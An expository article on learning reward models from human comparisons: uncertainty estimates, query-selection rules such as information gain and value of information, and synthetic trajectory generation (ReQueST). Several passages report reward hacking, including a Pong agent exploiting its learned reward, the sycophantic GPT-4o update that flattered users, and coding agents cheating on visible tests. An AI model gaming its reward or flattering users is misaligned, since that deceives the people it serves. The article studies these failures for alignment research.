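# Synthetic trajectories for probing where a learned objective is uncertain

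## Learned objectives and unfamiliar behaviour

In reward learning, a machine learning system acquires its objective from human judgements instead of from a formula that a programmer wrote. People rate or compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the system towards behaviour that the second model scores highly. Chat assistants get much of their manner from this procedure, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can judge only a small sample of what a system might do, so the learned objective is a guess everywhere else. One way to reduce the guesswork is to generate synthetic trajectories, which are invented examples of behaviour that nobody has seen yet, pick out those on which the learned objective is most uncertain, and have people judge them before the system acts.

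### From judgements to a reward model

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as the positions of a robot arm and the motor commands between them. For a language model, it is a prompt with its response, or a longer transcript. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. This works for a game with a score, but less well when nobody knows how to write the goal as a function of a robot's sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Training can take thousands of hours of experience, so it is impractical for a person to assign every reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions and fitted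 a reward model to their feedback. This model predicts how good a behaviour is, and it supplied the reward for everything else.

Some reward models learn from scores that a labeller gives to single items. Each score is a number or a category, and the model learns to predict it by regression or classification. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had each step of a trajectory labelled good, neutral or unsafe, and assigned a fixed reward to each label.

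Others learn from comparisons: the labeller sees two trajectories and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons also worked much better than scores as training data on simulated robots, though neither had a steady advantage on Atari games. (The scores in that test came from the true reward, not from people. The gap on the robots therefore probably reflects how awkward it is to fit numbers whose scale varies a lot, and human inconsistency would come on top.)

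A comparison contains no number, so the fitting procedure needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of trajectory $A$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

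Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the labelled pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose clip $A$ has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, a total of 2, and clip $B$ has a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the labeller will choose $A$ with probability 0.73. If the labeller chooses $A$, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes the two totals slightly further apart. If the labeller chooses $B$, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them closer together, about 2.7 times as strongly.

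Adding 100 to both totals changes nothing, because only differences in score matter, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For language models, the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. The raw scores of two separately trained reward models are therefore not comparable until something fixes the constant, yet several methods for finding doubtful cases rely on comparing such scores. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the formula as the standard framework, with the same loss.

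A preference model predicts which of two behaviours a person will prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns any reward model into a preference model, and much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, but a preference model can also compare two behaviours directly without scoring each one. A cost model predicts whether, or how badly, a behaviour breaks a safety limit. It is kept separate from the reward model because, when rewards are summed, enough good steps can make up for an unsafe one. If a good step earns 1 and an unsafe step loses 10, a trajectory with eleven good steps and one unsafe step scores higher than a trajectory of neutral steps, which earn 0. With a separate cost model, a designer can require the cost to stay under a limit whatever the reward.

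### Many objectives fit the same labels

However many labels people give, they may leave the objective open. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway train that will hit the people on its track unless someone diverts it onto another. Take two candidate objectives. The consequentialist one minimises the number of people harmed. The deontologist one forbids diverting the train into anybody, whatever the numbers. With invented numbers, the cases look like this:

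| People on current track | People on other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert |
| 0 | 2 | stay | stay |
| 1 | 4 | stay | stay |
| 5 | 1 | divert | stay |

Reddy and colleagues imagine a training environment where cases like the top three rows are common and cases like the bottom row hardly ever occur. One judgement on the bottom row would settle which objective is right, but a labeller could judge ten thousand of the common cases without giving any evidence about it.

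Such cases lie in what the active learning literature calls the region of uncertainty. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), an unlabelled item is in this region if two models of the same type agree on all the labelled data but disagree on that item. For most models, finding the exact region takes too much computation, so in practice people approximate it.

Ordinary reward models disagree in the same way, even when no moral dilemma is involved. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same labels, again varying only the seed. The resulting 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out data similar to their training data. For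 summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter versions predicted the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 candidate summaries, they put different summaries first more than half the time.

That last figure could mean little on its own, since several of the 16 summaries may have been about equally good. It is more telling that reward models from other pretraining runs rated the chosen summary significantly lower than the model that picked it did, and that using larger models did not eliminate the difference. The disagreement also grew when Eisenstein and colleagues used one of the reward models to train a language model, a process that moved the language model's summaries away from the ones people had judged.

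### Reward hacking

Training does not keep a system close to the labelled cases, so disagreement elsewhere can be harmful. An agent that maximises a learned reward moves towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including behaviour the model scores too highly. The result is reward hacking, where behaviour scores well under the learned reward but is bad by the standard the reward was meant to capture.

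When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, describes a starker Atari experiment. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply.

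On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. This case differs from Pong because the clicks themselves were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted, and collecting more of them on unfamiliar conversations would not have fixed that. Synthetic trajectories can fill gaps in coverage, but they don't help when labellers reward the wrong thing.

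Sources disagree about how much of this persists. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward signal is a learned model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise treats it as a structural consequence of optimising a stand-in objective with a capable model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on frontier models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. These agents were gaming an automated check rather than a learned reward, so the figure applies only loosely to learned rewards. By contrast, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, a reward model's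 scores on unfamiliar cases do not become more accurate because the model trained on them cheats less.

### Missing labels and noisy labels

A reward model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more labels reduce it. The trolley case with five people on one track and one on the other is uncertain in this way until somebody labels it. Label noise is variation in the answers themselves, which occurs when labellers make mistakes, disagree with each other, or compare two equally good clips. Even if a thousand people compare two equally good clips, their answers will still split about evenly.

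The Bradley-Terry formula allows for noise when two totals are close, but it assigns almost no probability to mistakes when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. If the predicted totals differ by 10 and the labeller hits the wrong button, the loss under the plain formula is about 10, and this one mistake has a large effect on the reward model. With the 10% allowance, the loss is about 3.

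A predicted probability of one half can mean that nobody has labelled anything similar, or that people have labelled plenty of similar cases and are evenly split. A procedure that simply looks for predictions near one half will use some of its questions on cases of the second kind, where another label adds little. Accuracy figures do not separate the two either. The 3-billion-parameter models of Eisenstein and colleagues failed on 29% of summary pairs, but a larger model trained on the same data got 79.5% right, so at least eight points of the shortfall were not due to labeller disagreement.

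### Choosing what to ask

In active learning, a learner chooses which data people label for it. Settles gives a toy example with two overlapping groups of points. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained on 30 labels near its decision boundary reached 0.9. The gain was smaller for sorting real newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey, where accuracy after 30 labels was 0.81 with active learning and 0.73 with random selection.

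Settles distinguishes three active learning settings by where the questions come from. In the pool-based setting, the algorithm ranks a large set of unlabelled items and sends the most informative to the labeller. In the stream-based setting, items arrive one at a time, and the algorithm immediately decides whether each is worth labelling. In query synthesis, the algorithm constructs new items to be labelled.

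Query synthesis goes back to the membership queries of Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*. Angluin studied algorithms that identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle, an idealised teacher who always answers correctly. In a membership query, the algorithm names one element and the oracle replies whether it belongs to the set. In Angluin's poker example, the elements are pairs of hands, and the unknown set contains the pairs in which the first hand beats the second. The algorithm can ask about any two hands, including two straight flushes, a pairing that a learner watching real games might never see.

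Angluin identified two limits to this freedom. If the unknown set contains just one string of 20 binary digits, every "no" rules out a single candidate, and in the worst case the algorithm needs more than a million questions. Angluin also noted that an expert can judge X-rays of possible tumours, but in practice a system may have difficulty producing a simulated X-ray with the features its query requires. Queries are easier to generate when no person has to read them. Settles describes a laboratory robot that devised and ran its own yeast experiments, at a hundredth of the cost of randomly generated ones.

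Synthetic trajectories can help reward learning because pools and streams contain only what has already happened. A pool of ordinary train journeys will probably hold no case with five people on one track and one on the other. Collecting the missing case in the real world may also be dangerous, since the agent would have to enter unsafe states to learn about them, for example by driving into a ditch. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a small navigation task with this problem. The agent trains from one corner of a square and stops exploring once it finds the goal, so it never meets the trap near the opposite corner. At test time it starts from that opposite corner.

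The remedy is a loop, which Reddy and colleagues built in a fairly pure form under the name ReQueST:

1. Generate: a generative model proposes trajectories. It often includes a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions.
2. Score: an acquisition function estimates how useful a label on each trajectory would be.
3. Label: a person, or something standing in for one, judges the trajectories with the best scores.
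4. Retrain: the reward, cost or preference model learns from the enlarged set of labels.
5. Repeat until the labeller is satisfied with the model's predictions, and only then let the agent act.

Only the labels add outside information. The generator is trained on recorded behaviour, and the acquisition function usually relies on the reward model's predictions. This may be enough for the trolley case, because a generator trained on examples with people on either track can put five on one and one on the other. It is much less clear how the same generator would produce a third track, or how the acquisition function would give a high score to a case the reward model is confidently wrong about. It is an open question whether a generator built from the learner's data and models can produce anything they do not already contain.

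## Measuring uncertainty and choosing what to ask

A generator can produce thousands of trajectories in the time a person takes to judge one, so most are never labelled. The acquisition function selects the ones that are. It needs an estimate of how uncertain the learned objective is about a behaviour, and a rule for turning that estimate into the expected usefulness of a label. Some rules that seem reasonable favour questions whose answers give the reward model no new information.

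### Estimating what the labels leave open

A single reward model gives a trajectory one score, which doesn't indicate how many labels support it. Researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty by keeping many reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well and measuring how much their predictions differ.

The Bayesian method gives every candidate a probability. Suppose the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. For a self-driving car, the features $\Phi$ might include its speed and its distance from other cars, and the weights $\omega$ express how much a person cares about each. The designer starts with a prior distribution over $\omega$. When the person picks option $q$ from query $Q$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

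$$P(\omega \mid Q, q) \propto P(q \mid Q, \omega)\, P(\omega),$$

where $P(q \mid Q, \omega)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice. Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The posterior has no simple formula, so Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, represent it by a random sample of weight vectors.

This works for a handful of weights but not for the millions of parameters in a neural network. In the larger experiments of *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) therefore treat everything below the network's last layer as a fixed set of features and compute an approximate posterior for the last layer alone. The resulting estimate leaves out any uncertainty about the features themselves.

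A stricter method uses no probabilities. It keeps every reward function that fits all the labels, a set known in active learning as the version space, and takes the range of values that these functions give a behaviour. For example, a robot waiter might lose one point per minute and $w$ points per spill, with $w$ unknown. If a customer would rather wait two extra minutes than have one spill, $w$ is above 2. If the customer would rather have a spill than wait ten extra minutes, $w$ is below 10. The penalty for three spills is then between 6 and 30 points, while a trajectory without spills has no uncertainty. The range gives a worst case, which is useful when safety is at stake, but one careless answer can permanently exclude the true $w$. The set is also hard to compute when there are many features. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes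 a shortcut that fits a classifier to the comparisons and picks the query closest to its decision boundary, because either answer to that query should rule out a large part of the set.

For neural networks the usual method is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement so that some comparisons appeared twice and others not at all. Where labels are plentiful, the members have to agree. Elsewhere nothing forces them to, and the spread of their predictions, or ensemble disagreement, serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. (It misses any error that all the members share.)

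Since raw scores from separately trained reward models are not comparable, it is safer to measure the variance of the predicted preferences. For an ensemble of $M$ reward models and a query that pairs trajectories $A$ and $B$,

$$p_m = \sigma\big(R_m(A) - R_m(B)\big), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m, \qquad V = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses a coarser version that records only which trajectory each member ranks higher. If a fraction $f$ of the members rank $A$ higher, the variance is $f(1-f)$. This ignores the margins, so three models that predict 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 get the same score as three that predict 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, although the first group barely disagrees.

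### Epistemic neural networks

Each added member increases the compute an ensemble needs, and in practice most have ten or fewer. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general design that can need much less compute. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, which the user draws at random. If the output for some behaviour changes with $z$, the network is uncertain about that behaviour in a way that more data could resolve. An ensemble is the simplest case, where $z$ is the number of the member to run.

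Their own version adds a small network, the epinet, to a large conventional one:

$$f(x, z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{g(x, z)}_{\text{trained}} + \underbrace{g_0(x, z)}_{\text{fixed}}.$$

Both small parts take the base network's internal features of $x$ as input, so the base network, which needs the most computation, runs only once however many values of $z$ the user tries. The fixed part's random parameters make the output vary with $z$ from the start. Training pushes $g$ to cancel this variation near the training data, but the variation remains far from the data.

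Osband and colleagues test such estimates by looking at joint predictions, which cover several labels together. Suppose a classifier gives a drawing a 0.5 chance each of being labeled "rabbit" or "duck". If people are evenly split about the drawing, two people's labels will match half the time. If the drawing plainly shows one animal but the classifier lacks the data to tell which, their labels will always match. The prediction for a single label is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a joint prediction. Osband and colleagues prove that accurate single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas accurate joint predictions lead to near-optimal ones.

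On the ImageNet photo collection, a classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of those classifiers. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that the advantage persisted on data unlike the training data, which matters here because synthetic trajectories are off-distribution by design. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues built a reward model by putting ten small networks on top of a frozen language model. Together, the ten predicted single preferences about as well as one network did, but their joint predictions were much better.

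### Scoring a query

Suppose three reward models are equally likely to be right. On query A, all three predict a 0.5 chance that the labeller will choose the first option. On query B, two predict a 0.95 chance and the third predicts 0.05.

Predictive entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is:

$$h(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p).$$

Predictive entropy has a maximum of 1 bit here, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and query A reaches it. Query B has an average prediction of 0.65 and an entropy of 0.93 bits, so predictive entropy ranks A higher. B should rank higher, because all three models make the same prediction about A and no answer to it can favour one model over another. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites toy demonstrations in which choosing queries by predictive entropy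 repeatedly leads to places where the labels are noisy.

Volume removal scores a query by how many candidate reward functions its answer would eliminate. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used it for a simulated self-driving car. The algorithm synthesised pairs of trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, aiming for pairs with the highest score. It found the right reward faster than methods that did not select queries actively and methods that did not synthesise them.

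The volume removed by a labeller's answer is the total probability lost when each model's probability is multiplied by the probability it gave to that answer. The three models each start with a probability of one third. On query B, the loss is 0.35 if the labeller picks the first option and 0.65 if the labeller picks the second. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the expected loss is 0.455. On query A, every model loses exactly half its probability whichever option the labeller picks, so the expected loss is 0.5. Query A again scores higher, even though either answer leaves the three models equally probable, as they were before.

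With two options, the expected loss is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This depends only on the average prediction, so volume removal ranks pairs of trajectories in the same order as predictive entropy. Both scores are highest when the average prediction is one half, which is always the case when the labeller is shown the same trajectory twice. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, for any number of options $K$, a query made of $K$ identical trajectories achieves the highest possible score, $1 - 1/K$, even though the answer gives the robot no information.

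Near-identical options are also a problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate and considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. Volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the many local optima in its optimisation problem, which usually make the search settle on another query before it reaches the useless one. Lindner and colleagues, however, found that the method often got stuck.

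Information gain avoids the flaw. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function, and there are two ways to write it:

$$I = H[\omega] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\, H[\omega \mid q] = H[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H[q \mid \omega].$$

The left-hand form is the average reduction in uncertainty about which model is correct. Before query B, the three models are equally likely, which is 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The answer leaves 0.937 bits on average, a gain of about 0.65. The right-hand form, which Houlsby and colleagues recommend, is easier to compute because it needs only the entropies of yes-or-no answers, not a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query. It is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. For query B this is $0.934 - 0.286$, again about 0.65, and for query A it is $1 - 1 = 0$.

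The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer if the reward function were known. The choice between two identical trajectories is random under every reward function, so such a question now gets the lowest possible score. Questions that people find hard score lower for the same reason. In the experiments of Bıyık and colleagues, information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four simulated tasks. They also recruited 15 people for two of the simulations and 12 for a physical robot, and gave each person 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned with this method. In simulation, however, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so the comparison is stronger evidence of volume removal's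 faults than of how easy the information-gain questions were. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also reports that information gain learned faster than volume removal on the same four tasks.

Information gain also provides a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues proved that if each question carries a penalty in the same units as information gain, for example to reflect the time it takes to answer, the robot should stop when no available question's information gain exceeds its penalty. These calculations depend on the assumed model of how people choose. If people find a comparison harder than the Bradley-Terry formula implies, the calculated information gain will be too high.

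### Questions that change decisions

Information gain treats every bit of knowledge about the reward function as equally worth having. Value of information counts only the expected improvement in what the agent does afterwards. Write $G(\pi)$ for the return of a policy $\pi$, meaning the total reward the agent collects when it follows that way of choosing actions. Then

$$\mathrm{VOI}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi) \mid q]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)].$$

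Suppose the two options in query B are the only plans open to the agent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a prediction of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.94 in total reward. If the agent doesn't ask, it should follow the first plan, which is better according to two of the three models. If it asks, the labeller will pick the second plan with probability 0.35, and the agent should then switch, gaining 2.38 on average. The value of the question is therefore $0.35 \times 2.38$, or about 0.83 units of reward.

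The three models make the same predictions for query C as for B, but C compares two ways for a delivery robot to crash, into a wall or into a fence. All three models rate both crashes far below an ordinary safe delivery. The answer would reveal as much about the reward function as the answer to B, but the robot would make the same delivery either way.

| | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|
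| Predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Expected volume removed | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Variance of predictions | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Value of information (reward) | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

Dwaracherla and colleagues may have encountered queries like C. Their "infomax" method generates 100 responses to a prompt and selects the pair with the highest variance $V$ for feedback. It did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind a method that compares only responses with some chance of being the best. They suggest that infomax may have kept refining the scores of responses that earlier feedback had already shown to be poor.

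Value of information takes a lot of computation because it requires finding a new best policy for every possible answer to every candidate query. The designer must also know which decisions the agent will face, which Houlsby and colleagues give as a reason to prefer information gain.

Lindner and colleagues designed Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) to get much of the benefit at a manageable cost. They illustrate it with a robot that has four moves in which to collect food from a small maze. It doesn't know how much its owner likes each item, but more food is always better, which leaves two routes that could be the best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs ratings for the apple and the corn. It can ask two questions instead of four. In general the algorithm works like this:

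1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each. These are the plausibly optimal policies.
2. Among them, pick the two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in return, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$, is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query with the highest information gain about that difference.
4. Update the posterior with the answer and repeat.

When the posterior is Gaussian, the calculations reduce to variances. The algorithm picks the two policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, then picks the query that would lower that variance the most.

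In one test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with ratings computed from a known reward. The table shows the regret (how far the learned policy's return fell short of the best policy's) after 20 queries.

| Selection method | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

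Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward did no better here than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions along the entire corridor. IDRL started with clips near the starting position and moved farther along as the policy improved. Its reward model was more accurate where it mattered, though not necessarily overall. IDRL took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods. Computing the candidate policies only once cut that to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, with regrets of 7.6 and 12.

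IDRL's advantage was smaller in other experiments. In a simple driving task, it barely beat plain information gain. With a neural reward model and 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average across eight standard simulated-robot tasks but did worse than random selection on a few of them. It also drew its queries from a wider pool that included behaviour from the candidate policies, and on some tasks it did better without that behaviour. A known reward function supplied the answers in all these experiments, so they don't show how well IDRL works when real people make mistakes.

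A more basic limitation is that IDRL looks for a good policy in one environment. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the best way to learn a reward model that carries over to others. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give an example of why this matters in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. A customer setting up a flight-buying agent wants cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. The best of the training flights is a $7 nonstop, and the customer adjusts the reward function until the agent picks it. Overnight flights never caused a problem in training, so the customer forgets to penalise them, and on the next trip the agent buys a cheap overnight flight.

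Active inverse reward design shows the user a small set of reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour. In the example, the user compares two reward functions that ignore layovers. One would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. The customer picks the second, which reveals their dislike of overnight travel. Neither flight is the best in the training set, so the answer doesn't help choose among those flights, but it prevents a bad purchase on the next trip.

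Mindermann and colleagues choose queries by information gain about the true reward. With simulated users and 20 queries, this led to substantially lower regret in new environments than random queries did. The gap widened over time, probably because random queries rarely addressed the little uncertainty that remained. These results give a designer who wants to prepare an agent for unfamiliar situations a reason to use some labels on query C, since a robot that never has to choose between the wall and the fence in training may have to on an icy road.

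### Disagreement against random selection

Christiano and colleagues (2017) called expected value of information the ideal basis for choosing queries but left it to future work. Their algorithm instead drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show to a person and kept those on which the three reward models' predictions varied most. They compared this with picking pairs at random, using labels computed from the true reward. The simulated robot experiments used 700 labels and five runs per task, and the Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and usually three runs per game. The results were mixed, and on some tasks selection by disagreement made the agent perform worse than random selection. Noisy labels cannot explain this, since the labels came from the true reward. However, three models give only a rough estimate of variance, and disagreement does not account for whether an answer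 would affect the agent's behaviour.

Later tests of selection by disagreement gave slightly better results. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, a 2022 study of simulated manipulation tasks, found that it helped in some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) varied the number of randomly chosen labels that came before active selection on a simulated running robot. Disagreement beat random selection at every number tested, with the largest gain at 50 initial labels. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without active selection. If that is right, selection by disagreement is worthwhile only when there are enough labels to train the ensemble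 but too few to train a good reward model without it.

*LEMUR* (2026) found that picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large gave only a modest gain over random selection. Clip length mattered significantly more. The selection rule was based on entropy, so the result does not test information gain.

Even a clear improvement over random selection can be hard to interpret. Cases that cause disagreement may also have low scores, and training on difficult examples can help for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. To control for this in language-model training, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a comparison group of prompts with the same initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement. Its pilot experiments include only the random comparison, and none of the other tests described here reports such a control. ReQueST does not rely on disagreement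 alone, since only one of its four acquisition functions measures the reward model's uncertainty.

### What no trajectory can settle

Different reward functions can rank all the available trajectories in the same order, so no number of comparisons between those trajectories can distinguish the functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data.

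Part of it is harmless. Imagine a reward function that gives a robot 5 extra points for entering the kitchen and takes 5 away when it leaves. If every trajectory begins and ends outside the kitchen, the totals don't change. The general form is potential shaping,

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Psi(s') - \Psi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\Psi$ assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Added up over a whole trajectory, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Psi$ of the starting state. When that number is the same for all starting states, comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect the change. The best policies also stay the same, so the agent loses nothing.

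Disagreement about the rewards for individual steps can mislead an acquisition function, even when it has no effect on how whole trajectories compare. For example, two reward models might differ by 5 points on the step into a kitchen but agree about every whole trajectory. A score based on the variance of the rewards for individual steps would keep requesting labels that cannot reduce that variance. A score based on the variance of predicted preferences between whole trajectories would correctly be zero.

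The size of the gaps between outcomes can also remain unknown. If people always choose the better trajectory, their answers reveal only the order of the outcomes. For example, if someone prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a broken parcel, the robot still can't determine whether a faster delivery is worth the risk of breaking the parcel. Mistakes help to measure the gaps. If people choose one trajectory over another 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 1. This works only if people's mistakes follow the formula closely, and they probably don't. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles, such as a guaranteed slow delivery against a fast one with a 10% risk of breakage, determine the relative sizes of the gaps without relying on mistakes.

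The more dangerous gap concerns events that cannot happen in the training environment. No trajectory from that environment contains them, so comparisons do not constrain their rewards. This does no harm until the agent moves to an environment where they can happen. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward there depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm. Learning from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons can be even less reliable. They prove that wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, the expected reward that such a method learns could be anything.

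One suggestion is to combine data from several environments. Synthetic trajectories could supply such data with little effort, but only if the generator depicts events that cannot happen in the training environment.

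## Synthesising trajectories by optimisation: the ReQueST algorithm

ReQueST is short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation". It starts from a rough candidate trajectory and repeatedly adjusts the states and actions to make a label on the trajectory more useful. Sadigh and colleagues had synthesised queries for a simulated car in a similar way, but they supplied the car's equations of motion, and the reward had only a few unknown weights. The full version of ReQueST uses neural networks to learn both the dynamics and the reward, and the states can be images.

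### Generated queries for image classifiers

Researchers first combined deep generative models with active learning on a simpler problem, sorting pictures into two classes. Each query is a single picture, so the generator needs no model of dynamics. Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, used a generative adversarial network. It consists of a generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture, and a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated pictures look real. Zhu and Bento trained theirs on unlabelled pictures and then solved

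$$\min_z \big|\, W^\top \phi(G(z)) + b \,\big|.$$

The expression between the bars is the classifier's output for the generated picture, a weighted sum of features $\phi$ plus a constant. The output is positive for one class and negative for the other, so by looking for values near zero, the search finds pictures that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either class. People labelled ten pictures at a time, and the classifier was retrained after each batch.

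The method did well when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. Zhu and Bento trained a classifier to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on USPS, a collection with different handwriting. With 250 labels, the classifier reached 76.4% accuracy using generated queries and 67.9% using randomly selected pictures. Training on all 11,000 MNIST pictures gave 70.4%. But when the test digits also came from MNIST, accuracy with generated queries began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect that the search kept returning nearly identical pictures because the boundary between the classes hardly moved from one batch to the next. A learner that selects from a pool of real pictures avoids this problem because it eventually uses up the ones near the boundary. On USPS, adding a batch of random pictures after every five batches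 of generated ones worked better than either method alone.

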